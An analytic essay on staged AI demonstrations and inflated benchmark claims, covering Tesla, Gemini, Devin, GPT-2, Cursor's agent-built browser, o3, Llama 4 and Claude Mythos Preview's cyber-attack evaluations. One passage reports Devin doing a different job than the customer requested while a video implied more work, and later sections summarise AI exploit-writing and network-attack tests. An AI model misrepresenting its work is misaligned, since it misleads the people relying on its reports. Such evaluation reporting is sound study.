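In July 2022, Ashok Elluswamy, Tesla's director of Autopilot software, testified in a lawsuit over a fatal crash about how his team had made a video promoting self-driving. KSL's *Tesla video promoting self-driving was staged, engineer testifies* reports that the car used a 3D map to follow a predetermined route from a house in Menlo Park to Tesla's headquarters. Drivers had taken over during test runs, and one car had hit a fence while the team was trying to show that it could park with nobody inside. Elluswamy said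 the system in the video was not the one in cars then on sale. Carpenter (2023), in *Did Tesla’s Autopilot claims cross the line?*, quotes him saying that the aim was "to portray what was possible to build into the system".

Viewers could not have learned any of this from the footage. The New York Times reported the mapping and a crash in 2021, citing anonymous sources, and Reuters reported the testimony in January 2023, more than six years after the video. At most, the video showed that a car with a prepared map could complete one route on a successful run. In early 2023 Tesla still warned on its website that its driver-assistance features "do not make the vehicle autonomous". In June 2025 it began a small robotaxi service in Austin, Texas, with the driver's seat empty and an employee elsewhere in the car as a safety monitor.

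### Google's conversation with Gemini, 2023

In December 2023 Google published a video called "Hands-on with Gemini" to introduce its new family of models. In it, someone draws, gestures and shuffles cups, while Gemini appears to watch and comments aloud. A caption disclosed that Google had shortened the answers and cut the delays. But Google's staff had given Gemini still frames from the footage and typed questions, not live video or speech.

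Google published many of the real prompts the same day. In the video, Gemini recognises a game of rock, paper, scissors from silent gestures. *How it's Made* (Chen, 2023) shows that when Gemini saw only the fist, it described a person knocking on a wooden door. It named the game when given all three pictures at once and the hint "it's a game". For the cup trick, the prompt went through two swaps before asking about a third, and Chen acknowledges that Gemini sometimes failed, particularly when someone swapped two empty cups.

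Parmy Olson of Bloomberg first reported the discrepancy. TechCrunch then compared the video with the prompts and called it fake, noting that Google had not said which version of Gemini it used and had published no prompts for one of the main scenes. Fortune (2023) quotes a Google vice-president, Sissie Hsiao, who replied that the video was "completely real" because the prompts and responses were. Gemini did produce the answers, but the video misrepresented the prompts. The Decoder (2023) argues that Gemini had the underlying abilities even though the live interaction was not real. Someone who dismissed the video entirely would therefore have underestimated how well Gemini could interpret pictures.

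Four months later, Gizmodo's *Google’s Gemini Demo* called the demonstration "still nowhere close to reality". Google opened a live audio and video interface to developers in December 2024, a year after the video. AI Engineer's *Building a Multimodal Study Agent with Gemini* (2026) describes a Gemini service that accepts images, audio and video and can converse in real time.

### Devin's freelance job, 2024

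The startup Cognition announced Devin in March 2024 as the first AI software engineer. Wu (2024) wrote in *Introducing Devin, the first AI software engineer* that the company had tried Devin on real jobs from Upwork, a freelance marketplace, "and it could do those too!" LeadDev reports that Patrick Collison, a Cognition backer, vouched that the examples were not just cherry-picked.

In April, Carl Brown, a software engineer with a YouTube channel called Internet of Bugs, went through the Upwork video step by step. The customer had asked for instructions on setting up an existing program, but Devin wrote code instead. The video showed Devin fixing errors, some of them in files that were not in the customer's program and that Devin had presumably created. The program's own instructions still worked after a one-line change. Brown did the job in about half an hour, while timestamps in the video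 showed Devin working for many hours and into the next day. Futurism's *Blame Devin* quotes his complaint that the video made it "look like Devin did a bunch of work".

Brown had no access to Devin, but he could check the claim because the job listing and the program were public and Cognition had left the timestamps on screen.

Devin went on general sale in December 2024 at $500 a month. An engineer at Liquid AI gave it ten tasks, for $212 in credits. *Testing Devin* (2024) reports that it fully succeeded at one and partly at another. *Thoughts On A Month With Devin* (2025), by a team at the research company Answer.AI, lists 20 tasks, of which 3 succeeded, 14 failed and 3 were inconclusive. The team could not predict which tasks would work, and Devin once spent more than a day attempting something the hosting service did not support.

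Across the two tests, Devin fully succeeded at 4 of 30 tasks, or 13%. Cognition had reported in its announcement that Devin resolved 13.86% of the problems in SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software faults. The close match is partly luck, since the tasks differed and Devin had changed in the meantime. But a reader who ignored the video and used the benchmark score would have forecast the results well, which supports Chan's advice to trust a company's specific figures over its headline.

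The Liquid AI engineer kept the subscription. By April 2025, he had learned to expect Devin to do 30–50% of a job and found it productive on those terms (*Thoughts on Devin after four months*, 2025). Amplifying (2026) repeats Cognition's statement that use by large companies grew 50% a month for six months, or about elevenfold in total. Amplifying found only two contributions by Devin in a sample of 1,805 public ones, but the sample excludes private code, which is mostly what large companies work on.

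### GPT-2 and the number of tries, 2019

Five years before Devin, OpenAI had been more open about how it produced its samples. In February 2019, OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* introduced GPT-2, a model that continued whatever text a person gave it. OpenAI withheld the full model for fear that people would use it to mass-produce fake news and spam, but it published eight samples of the model's writing and stated how many tries each had taken.

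| Prompt | Tries |
|---|---|
| Theft of nuclear material from a train | 1 |
| OpenAI's own description of GPT-2 | 1 |
| A battle from *The Lord of the Rings* | 1 |
| Miley Cyrus caught shoplifting | 2 |
| Homework on the causes of the US Civil War | 5 |
| English-speaking unicorns in the Andes | 10 |
| Acceptance speech by a resurrected John F. Kennedy | 25 |
| An argument against recycling | 25 |

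OpenAI's eight GPT-2 samples took 70 tries in total, or about nine tries per sample. OpenAI also said that GPT-2 wrote something reasonable about half the time on topics common in its training data. Readers could tell that this rate did not apply to every prompt, because one sample took 25 tries. If OpenAI stopped at the first good sample, a prompt with a 50% success rate would need 25 or more tries only about once in 17 million cases. A count of 25 suggests a rate nearer 4%, although a single count is compatible with anything from about 0.1% to 14%.

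OpenAI may instead have generated a batch of samples for each prompt and printed the best one. This is quite likely for the larger counts, because they are round numbers. A reader would then know how strict the selection was, but not how many of the other 24 Kennedy speeches were nearly as good.

OpenAI did not say how many prompts it tried before choosing these eight. In a footnote it acknowledged "some meta-cherry-picking", but said the samples were not too unrepresentative. Readers could check this, because OpenAI also posted hundreds of unselected samples. In May it released about 250,000 outputs for each model size and setting, including for the full model, which it was still withholding.

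OpenAI released GPT-2 in four sizes between February and November 2019. By August, it had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated the model, so withholding it had given OpenAI a lead of less than six months over them. In a Cornell study, 72% of readers in one group judged GPT-2's news articles credible, compared with 83% for real articles from The New York Times. But a person had chosen which GPT-2 articles to show, so the 72% reflects human selection as well as the model's writing.

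When OpenAI released the full GPT-2 model in November, it reported that readers rated the model's text 6.91 out of 10 for credibility, against 6.72 for the already-public model half its size. OpenAI said it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far", but acknowledged that it could not know of every threat. The samples had been a fair guide to what GPT-2 could write, but the warnings about harm remained unconfirmed. In MIT Technology Review, Oren Etzioni, then head of the Allen Institute for AI, applauded the gradual release but questioned "whether all the fanfare was warranted". *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* makes a similar complaint about the model Anthropic withheld in 2026.

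### A browser and a compiler written by teams of agents, 2026

In January 2026 Cursor, which makes a coding tool, announced that AI agents had spent close to a week building a web browser from scratch and written over a million lines of code. Its chief executive said that the browser "kind of works" and that the agents had run without human intervention. *Cursor used a swarm of AI agents powered by OpenAI* (Goldman, 2026) reports that his post drew more than 6 million views.

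Cursor published the browser's code but no instructions for turning it into a program. Two days later, the pseudonymous programmer embedding-shapes reported in *Cursor's latest "browser experiment" implied success without evidence* (2026) that an attempt to do so had stopped with 34 errors. None of the last 100 saved versions worked either, and embedding-shapes concluded that the browser had apparently never run.

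That conclusion was too harsh. Cursor soon added instructions, and on 19 January Willison (2026) reported in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* that he had followed them and got a working browser. Google's home page had unstyled buttons and a stray plus sign, but the pages he tried were legible and looked mostly correct. The code had changed since the announcement, so his test does not show what state it was in that day.

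Wilson Lin, the engineer in charge, later explained the broken versions in *Wilson Lin on FastRender* (Willison, 2026). He says that at the peak, about 2,000 agents worked at once and saved thousands of changes an hour. The system tolerated small errors because checking every change would have slowed every agent down. At that pace, 100 consecutive versions could cover as little as a few minutes of work, and some part of the program might be broken the whole time.

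Lin also said that people could stop the agents during a run but not steer them, which supports the claim about human intervention. But he had been working on the project since November and had designed the system that coordinated the agents. "From scratch" was an exaggeration too. The agents used one existing library to lay out pages and another to run JavaScript, and Lin demonstrated the browser with JavaScript switched off. He had never meant the browser for everyday use.

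Anthropic disclosed more about a similar project in February. *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes how Carlini set 16 agents to write a compiler, a program that translates source code into instructions a machine can run. After nearly 2,000 sessions, they had written a 100,000-line compiler that could compile the Linux operating system for three types of chip. The computing cost $20,000, or about $10 a session, not counting Carlini's time. According to Ars Technica's *Sixteen Claude AI agents working together created a new C compiler* (2026), the work took two weeks with minimal supervision.

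Carlini did more than that phrase suggests, since he built the tests and feedback that the agents used to judge their progress. ACCU's *Investigating an LLM generated C compiler* credits "a team at Anthropic plus an LLM", which seems fair. *Link* (2026), a short summary of Carlini's post, mentions limitations that he could not fix. For example, the compiler could not produce the 16-bit code that starts Linux on ordinary PCs, so it used an established compiler for that step. Some of the first outsiders to try Carlini's compiler found that it failed on a program that just prints a greeting, because it could not find standard files on their machines.

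Anthropic reported how earlier models did when Carlini gave them the same project. The first Opus 4 models could barely produce a working compiler. Opus 4.5 produced one that passed large test suites but could not handle large real programs. These failures make the newest model's success more informative, because readers can see that the project was at the very edge of what it could do. The success therefore does not show that the model could routinely do equally hard projects.

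### Which methods outsiders can detect

| Method | Example | Can outsiders detect it from what the company published? | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altered timing | Gemini's missing pauses | Sometimes, from captions or timestamps | An uncut recording |
| Altered input | Gemini's still frames and typed hints | Not from the video | The exact prompts |
| Hidden human help | A robot under remote control | Rarely | Control logs or a test in person |
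| Rehearsed task | Tesla's mapped route | No | A new task that an outsider chooses |
| Best of many attempts | Tesla's test runs | No | A count of attempts and tasks |
| Misdescribed task | Devin's Upwork job | Yes, if the original request is public | The request and the finished work |

Outsiders exposed the problems with Cursor's browser in two days and with Devin's freelance job in about a month, because they could inspect the code or the original task. They exposed the problems with the Gemini video in about a day, but only because Google had published the prompts. Tesla published nothing that outsiders could check, and the facts took five years to become public.

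Hidden human help is especially hard to detect in robotics, because a robot steered from another room can look just like one that steers itself. At a Tesla event in October 2024, staff remotely controlled some of what the company's humanoid robots did among the guests. Even an outsider who can touch the robot may not know who is controlling it. Repeating the task with the robot's outside connections cut off would be a better test, if its own software can run without them.

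A count of attempts and tasks would cost a company almost nothing to publish, but even OpenAI gave only the attempts for GPT-2.

### From demonstration to dependable product

Defenders of such videos can reply that products often later do what the videos showed. Oriol Vinyals of Google DeepMind said that the Gemini video showed what using the model "could look like", and Elluswamy similarly said that Tesla's showed what was possible to build. On this view, a staged demonstration is a forecast, and the question is how long the product will take to match it.

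| Demonstration | Nearest public equivalent | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, February 2019 | Full model released, November 2019 | 9 months |
| Gemini, December 2023 | Live audio and video for developers, December 2024 | 12 months |
| Devin, March 2024 | One customer finds it productive for part of a job, April 2025 | 13 months |
| Tesla, October 2016 | Not on sale by January 2023; robotaxis with a safety monitor, June 2025 | More than 6 years |

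The median delay is about a year, but the standard of success varies between rows of the table. OpenAI chose to delay GPT-2, which already worked. At 13 months, Devin was still not finishing freelance jobs by itself. If success meant dependable work without supervision, the delays for Devin and Tesla would be longer.

Four cases are also very few. Even if the next demonstration were drawn from the same population, there would be a one in five chance that its delay was shorter than all four and a one in five chance that it was longer than all four. Nor are these a random sample, because they are famous mostly for the arguments they caused. That leaves out demonstrations that quietly became good products and those that everyone forgot. The browser and the compiler are too recent to include. Willison had predicted that someone would build a browser mostly with AI by 2029. After seeing Cursor's,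 Willison (2026) now expects a small team using AI to have built one fit for everyday use by then.

Much of the difference between Tesla and the rest probably comes from how reliable the product has to be. A writer can throw away nine bad paragraphs and keep the tenth, and a programmer can use half of what Devin produces, but a car that crashes on one trip in ten is useless. When people can easily discard failures, a product may become useful soon after its first real success, so an estimator who dismisses a staged video entirely may be proved wrong within a year or so. But the first success is very weak evidence of when a product will be ready if each failure is dangerous.

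## Scores announced before release: OpenAI's o3 and Meta's Llama 4

A benchmark score is harder to stage than a video, but the model tested may not be the one customers get. OpenAI announced scores for o3 in December 2024, four months before releasing the model. When Meta launched Llama 4 in April 2025, it cited a leaderboard rating for a version it never released. Outsiders later tested the released version of each model.

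### What OpenAI announced and what it sold

OpenAI presented o3 in a broadcast on 20 December 2024. According to notes Willison took during the broadcast, only researchers who wanted to help with safety testing would get access at first.

The first was on FrontierMath, a set of very hard, mostly unpublished mathematics problems from the research institute Epoch AI. The Decoder reports that o3 scored 25.2%, when no other model had reached 2%. OpenAI ran that test itself.

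The second was on ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles that people find easy and that require inferring a rule from a few examples. The ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that maintains the test, ran o3 on 100 puzzles it keeps off the internet. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024), o3 scored 75.7% when it generated 6 samples per puzzle and 87.5% when it generated 1,024, which took about 172 times as much computing and roughly halved the failure rate. ARC Prize now puts the cost per puzzle at $26 for the smaller run and $4,560 for the larger, though *ARC-AGI-2* (2025), which introduced the next version of the test, estimated $200 and $20,000. A person would solve a puzzle for about $5.

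OpenAI released o3 on 16 April 2025, and both organisations tested it within a week.

| Test | Unreleased o3, December 2024 | Released o3, April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 25.2% (OpenAI's test) | About 10% (Epoch AI's test) |
| ARC-AGI-1, smaller computing budgets | 75.7% | 41% on the low setting, 53% on medium |
| ARC-AGI-1, largest computing budget | 87.5% | No valid score on the high setting |

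On the high setting, the released o3 often ran out of time or returned nothing. It answered 37 of the 100 puzzles and got 82% of those right, so its score on the full set could have been anywhere from about 30% to 93%. ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) explains that the foundation kept the 82% off its leaderboard because the answers that came back first were more often correct, and the unanswered puzzles tended to be ones that o3 also failed on weaker settings.

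### Where the gap came from

In December, Mark Chen, OpenAI's head of research, told viewers that o3 got over 25% on FrontierMath "in aggressive test-time compute settings", meaning that it used a great deal of computing while answering. A TechCrunch article republished by BusinessGhana points out that OpenAI's December results also included a lower score, which matched what Epoch later found. *OpenAI’s o3* (Crouse, 2025) says the model did worse than OpenAI originally stated, but that is true only of the higher score.

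The December and April tests differed in several ways, including the amount of computing used and the scaffolding, which is the prompts, tools and procedures that testers use with a model.

| Possible cause | FrontierMath | ARC-AGI-1 |
|---|---|---|
| Different model | Documented | Documented |
| More computing per question | Documented, amount undisclosed | Documented |
| Different problems | Documented | Ruled out |
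| Different scaffolding | Possible | Possible |
| Training on similar problems | OpenAI denied using the benchmark | Documented for the December model |

OpenAI confirmed to ARC Prize that the released o3 was a different model from the December one, had less computing power available, and was tuned for chat and other products. Wenda Zhou of OpenAI, quoted by Candid.Technology, said the changes made it cheaper to run and "more useful in general". OpenAI had also trained the December model on 75% of ARC-AGI-1's public training puzzles. These puzzles are meant for training and are separate from the 100 test puzzles, but ARC Prize never got to test a version that hadn't been trained on them, so nobody outside OpenAI knows how much the training helped.

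Differences in the problem set and missing answers can't account for the whole gap. Epoch used an updated FrontierMath with 290 problems, while OpenAI had used 180. A score of 10% on 290 problems is 29 correct answers. Even if all 29 were among OpenAI's 180, the released model would have scored only 16% on that set. On ARC-AGI-1, the model at its medium setting failed to return 7 of the 100 answers, and ARC Prize marked them wrong. Marking them all right would raise its score from 53% to 60%, still short of 75.7%. The rest of the gap must come from the model, the computing power and possibly the scaffolding, and nobody has published a test that separates them.

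Scaffolding can matter that much. In September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gave results for a newer test, made up of small games with unstated rules. The model scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard scaffolding, which carries forward only the notes the model chooses to write. It scored 99.9%, and cost less to run, with scaffolding that preserved its hidden reasoning between moves and condensed long histories. An estimator who relied only on the standard scaffolding would have underestimated what the model could do with settings available to OpenAI's paying customers. ARC Prize now publishes both scores.

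### Who paid for FrontierMath

When Epoch introduced FrontierMath in November 2024, most readers assumed that no AI company had the problems. More than 60 mathematicians had contributed problems, under instructions that forbade even emailing about them. On the day OpenAI announced o3, Epoch added a line to its paper thanking OpenAI for its support. The following month, a post on the forum LessWrong, *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, complained that many contributors had not known about the funding.

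Epoch AI then explained in *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* that OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems, owned them, and had access to the statements and solutions, except for the solutions to a planned holdout set of 50. Epoch needed OpenAI's permission to disclose the company's role. It asked before the benchmark's November launch but received permission only shortly before the o3 announcement, and even then it did not mention who owned the problems or who could see them.

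Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch apologised in the LessWrong discussion and said the contract had prevented Epoch from revealing the funder. That only partly excuses Epoch, which acknowledges that it could always have told contributors an AI company was paying, without naming it. Some contributors might have refused to help an AI developer improve its models if they had known, and they would have had reason to object even if every published score was accurate.

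Besiroglu said OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the problems. Commenters asked for a written promise, and one contributor replied that even this would be hard to check. Others noted that a company can benefit without training on the problems, by testing many experimental models on them and keeping the changes that raise the score. OpenAI responded that it had not used FrontierMath data to guide the development of o1 or o3 at all. The short time between the creation of the problems and the announcement makes this plausible, but outsiders could not verify it.

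Epoch had not verified the 25% either. Its lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, thought the score was legitimate but wrote that Epoch couldn't vouch for it "until our independent evaluation is complete". Besiroglu had described the holdout set as if it already existed, but Glazer said Epoch was still developing it.

### What a holdout set can catch

Comparing a model's scores on the held-out problems and on the rest can expose memorised answers. It is less useful for detecting whether a developer tuned the model on the remaining problems, since tuning may raise both scores. To the extent that it does, the model has become better at this kind of problem, though perhaps not at mathematics in general. OpenAI would also receive the statements of the 50 held-out problems, so it could in principle have paid mathematicians to solve them.

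Fifty problems are also too few to detect a small advantage. If a model's true rate is 25%, its score on 50 problems will typically be off by about six percentage points by chance. A holdout set does not account for differences in computing power or model version unless the testers can run the version that earned the announced score.

Epoch later made the comparison on Tier 4, a harder group of problems it added to FrontierMath. OpenAI had 28 of the 48 test problems, and Epoch held out the other 20. Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro solved 5 of the 28 (18%) and 10 of the 20 (50%). Epoch correctly concluded that there was no evidence of over-fitting. But if the two groups were equally hard for the model, a split this favourable to the held-out problems would occur only about one time in fifty. The held-out problems may have been easier, which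 could have hidden some advantage on the 28 that OpenAI had. Running a rival company's model on both groups would help show whether the held-out problems were easier. The result is also only indirect evidence about o3, because it concerns a later model.

Errors in the answer key turned out to be a bigger problem. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026) records that Epoch corrected or removed 42% of the problems in June 2026. Scores then rose across the board, while the ranking of models stayed similar, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). The original benchmark therefore probably understated what models could do, and both of o3's scores may have been too low.

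### Llama 4 and the 27 private variants

On 5 April 2025, Meta released two Llama 4 models, Scout and Maverick, for anyone to download. Its announcement gave a rating of 1,417 on LMArena, a website where people compare two anonymous answers to their own prompt and vote for the better one. The site converts the votes into ratings like those in chess, and 1,417 was enough for second place.

The rating was for what Meta called an "experimental chat version" of Maverick, which it had tuned for conversation and did not release. Meta had disclosed this, but not prominently. LMArena said Meta should have made it clearer that the model was customised to please voters, and changed its rules. It then added the version of Maverick that people could download, which ranked 32nd.

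Later that month, Singh and colleagues published *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), a study of how companies used LMArena. They found that Meta had tested 27 private variants on the site in the months before the Llama 4 launch. Companies could enter variants under false names and leave low scores unpublished. The researchers identified the variants partly by asking the anonymous models who had made them. Models sometimes answer this question incorrectly, so 27 is an estimate.

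If 27 variants are equally good and their ratings differ only by luck, the highest rating will be, on average, about two standard deviations above the variants' true level. Singh and colleagues entered two identical copies of one model and got ratings 17 points apart. One pair gives only a rough estimate, but it suggests a standard deviation of about 15 points, which would inflate the highest of 27 ratings by about 30 points.

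That is enough to gain several places near the top of a crowded leaderboard, but the fall from second to 32nd place was more than 100 points, so most of the difference between the two versions of Maverick was probably real. A 100-point lead means voters would choose the experimental version about 64% of the time. Its answers were long, chatty and full of emojis, which can win votes without making a model better at programming or mathematics.

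LMArena's co-founder Ion Stoica called the study's analysis questionable. The organisation said it was not unfair for one company to submit more models than another, because all of them were allowed to, though Singh and colleagues said only a few companies had known they could test so many variants. LMArena also objected to treating variants as equally good, since the best of several different models may have won on merit, and said that a released model keeps collecting new votes, so the effect of early luck fades. The last two points are sound, but a company can still announce the lucky rating on launch day, when most people are paying attention.

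The researchers wanted LMArena to limit private variants and publish all their scores. LMArena answered that it made no sense to publish scores for models the public could not try. That is a fair reason to leave those models out of the ranking, but not to withhold the number of variants, which readers need to correct the winning variant's score.

Meta denied boosting its scores artificially. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra’s evaluation metrics*, reports that Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, later admitted that the company had "fudged" the results. LeCun told the Financial Times that Meta's team had used different models for different benchmarks to get better numbers. He did not run the Llama team and had left Meta when he said this, but his description fits what LMArena found.

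### True scores for systems that buyers could not use

Nobody has shown that the main scores in these two cases misreported what happened in the tests. ARC Prize itself tested the December version of o3, and people on LMArena voted for the experimental version of Maverick. But buyers were mistaken if they assumed that the scores described the models they could get. OpenAI made this mistake less likely by saying that o3 was unreleased and that the top mathematics score needed extreme settings, whereas Meta published its rating on the same day as the downloadable model and under almost the same name.

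OpenAI has since had trouble keeping to this distinction. When it launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it raised the reported score of an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, on a cybersecurity test from 5.5% to 11.5%. Forlini reports that the higher figure came from a reasoning level that customers could not buy. The table in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* now gives 5.5%.

The lower figure is the right one for a customer, but the higher one may be more useful to a forecaster or a government trying to judge what a company can do. Someone who replaced o3's 25% with 10% after the April retest would have estimated the product well but underestimated what OpenAI could already do internally. GPT-5, which anyone could use, scored about 25% on FrontierMath in August 2025, eight months after the o3 announcement. In December 2025, GPT-5.2 Pro scored 90.5% on ARC-AGI-1 at $11.64 a puzzle, beating the result that had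 cost about $4,560 a puzzle a year earlier.

Neither benchmark now separates the best models. In OpenAI's September 2026 results, GPT-6 Astra scored 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 97.6% on the corrected Tier 4 of FrontierMath, or 40 of the 41 private problems. The released o3 had scored under 3% on ARC-AGI-2, the harder successor to ARC-AGI-1. In December 2026, *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 &amp; 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) reported 87.22% on ARC-AGI-2 from an openly available model running without internet access on four modest graphics processors.

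## Claude Mythos Preview: judging a model that few could use

Outsiders could correct the scores for o3 and Llama 4 because each company soon released a version that anyone could test. When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, it had no plan to release the model generally because it thought the model was too good at attacking software. OpenAI had once had a similar concern about GPT-2's ability to write fake news. Anyone else who wanted to judge Anthropic's claim had to rely on the company, on partners with free access, or on a few official testers.

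### What Anthropic claimed and what it showed

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) claimed that AI models could now "surpass all but the most skilled humans" at finding and exploiting software flaws. It said Mythos Preview had already found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Through the project, Anthropic gave the model to eleven launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. It also committed up to $100 million in usage credits.

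Anthropic described only a handful of the flaws in detail. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. Another had been in the video software FFmpeg for 16 years, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times. Software makers had so far fixed less than 1% of the flaws, so describing the rest would have helped attackers.

Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, published hashes for some of the rest. A hash is a short string computed from a document. Nobody can recover the document from it, but once the document is public, anyone can check that it produces the same string. Carlini and colleagues acknowledge that a hash proves only that Anthropic had a certain file on the day it published the hash, and that the file could have been empty.

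Anthropic disclosed more about the number of attempts behind its results than most companies do for a product video. Mythos Preview found the OpenBSD flaw during a set of about 1,000 runs, which cost under $20,000 in total and produced several dozen other findings. The run that found the flaw cost under $50, but Anthropic warns that this figure makes sense only in hindsight.

The claim of thousands of serious flaws depended on an extrapolation. Outside contractors had reviewed 198 of the model's reports and agreed exactly with its severity rating in 89% of them. Carlini and colleagues reasoned that, if the rest were similar, the model had found over a thousand more critical flaws and thousands more of high severity. But Anthropic sent its contractors the flaws it considered most severe, so the 198 were not a random sample.

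An attacker has to find a flaw and then write an exploit, a program that takes advantage of it. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) assesses the two abilities separately. They need separate assessment because the evidence that Mythos Preview was a leap forward is much stronger for writing exploits than for finding flaws.

### Turning flaws into attacks

In Anthropic's most striking comparison, two models tried to turn flaws in Firefox that Mozilla had already fixed into working exploits. The earlier model, Opus 4.6, succeeded only twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times. The target was a test program without the browser's outer defences, so these exploits would not have been enough to take over an ordinary user's computer. The models also worked repeatedly on one set of flaws, so the results are better evidence of reliability on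 that set than of an ability to exploit a wide range of flaws.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested the model independently. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level exercises, which no model could complete before April 2025. AISI also tested it on The Last Ones, a simulated company network where an attacker must complete 32 steps to take full control. AISI estimated that this would take a person about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, doing so in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6.

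The simulated network had no active defenders, and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms. AISI therefore concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once it was inside them, and could not say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones. But the model was still making progress when it reached the compute limit, so 3 in 10 probably understates what it could have done with more compute.

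### Two checkpoints under one name

AISI ran OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on the same network, and it also finished in 3 of 10 attempts. Compared with the first Mythos result, this suggested that OpenAI had released a model as capable as the one Anthropic was withholding. Several people argued that the two models were about equal.

They were comparing GPT-5.5 with an early checkpoint of Mythos Preview. Glasswing partners had received a stronger one on 7 April, which Epoch AI calls the April version. AISI later obtained a newer checkpoint too and published the results in AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*

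| Model | The Last Ones | Cooling Tower, a second simulated network |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, early checkpoint | 3 of 10 | Not completed |
| Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | 0 of 10 |

Ten attempts per model are too few to settle whether the newer checkpoint is better than GPT-5.5. The checkpoint finished The Last Ones six times and GPT-5.5 three times. If the two were equally good, the checkpoint would do at least that well in a split of nine successes about 18% of the time. The checkpoint also had all three successes on Cooling Tower, which would happen about 10% of the time if the models were equally good.

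Unlike with o3 and Llama 4, the version tested first was weaker than the one users got. An estimator who had learned from those cases to mark scores down would therefore have made their estimate less accurate. AISI concluded that later versions of the same model can noticeably change estimates even without a new release.

Some tests were also too easy to show whether Mythos Preview or GPT-5.5 was better. AISI had six exercises that would take a human expert eight hours or more. Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt. GPT-5.5 solved five of them every time, and the sixth too once AISI lifted its limit on computing.

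### Seven months ahead of trend

In June 2026 Epoch AI combined about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks, most of them tests of exploit writing, into a single index. The method estimates each test's difficulty and each model's ability together, so it can compare models that took different tests. Epoch then fitted a straight line to the progress of leading models since early 2025 and measured how far above the line each new model stood.

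The April version of Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead of the line, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5 months. The overlap between these intervals overstates the doubt about which model was better, because an error in the line would shift both estimates together.

Much of Mythos Preview's lead came from new and harder benchmarks. ExploitBench gives a model 41 known flaws in the engine that runs JavaScript in Chrome. Mythos Preview reached the top level, running code of its own choosing, on 21 of them. No other model reached that level on any flaw with the standard set-up, although one did on 2 with proprietary tools. ExploitGym has 898 known flaws in a wider range of software. With some security defences switched off, Mythos Preview exploited 157 of these in the intended way and Opus 4.6 exploited 15.

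Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) disclose in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* that Anthropic ran the Mythos trials on both benchmarks. It did so because the model's release was limited and few others could have run them. The risk that this flattered the results seems small for ExploitBench, because a program scored the exploits, every model had the same number of turns, and the benchmark's designers checked the transcripts.

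A seven-month lead is large for this field, but it is still only a matter of months. On the old trend, leading models would have reached the same level by early November 2026 without any leap. Cheng and colleagues similarly forecast in May that models at this level would become widely available within 6 to 12 months. Government tests of the Chinese model Kimi K3 offer one check on that forecast.

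### What small models saw when shown where to look

The evidence on finding flaws is more mixed. Within days of the announcement, the security company AISLE challenged the idea that finding such flaws required Anthropic's model. In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, Fort gave eight small or cheap models a function from the operating system FreeBSD that contained one of the flaws Anthropic had showcased. All eight spotted the flaw. The smallest model cost $0.11 per million tokens (word fragments).

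The OpenBSD flaw was harder. Only one of the eight worked out the whole problem, another worked out part of it, and a third declared the code secure.

A reader then pointed out that one of the models still reported a flaw in FreeBSD's corrected code. Fort reran seven of the models on both the flawed and corrected versions, most of them three times each. The models found the real flaw every time, but six of the seven wrongly reported a flaw in the corrected version at least once, in 13 of 19 runs altogether. The seventh made no errors, but three correct answers on the corrected code are compatible with a false-alarm rate as high as 63%.

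A model that called everything unsafe would also have scored eight out of eight on the first test. On the pooled results, these models were only about 1.5 times as likely to report a flaw in flawed code as in corrected code. Corrected code closely resembles flawed code, so the false-alarm rate on ordinary code is probably lower. But even a 10% rate would produce about 100 false alarms in a search through 1,000 functions with one real flaw.

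Fort replied that the false alarms supported his argument. He holds that the advantage in this business lies in the whole system, meaning the software and expertise used to choose what to examine and check the results, and that a good system would catch such errors. He also notes that Anthropic's system narrowed the search by ranking files and giving each copy of the model a different file to start from.

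That is a fair comparison of the designs, but the tests differed. Mythos Preview did its own ranking, whereas people who already knew where the flaw was gave the small models the right function, along with hints about the surrounding program. Fort acknowledges this and describes the results as an upper bound on what the small models would achieve in a fully autonomous search. The experiment shows that recognising the FreeBSD flaw took no rare ability, but it does not show whether a small model could have searched the whole of FreeBSD and picked that function out.

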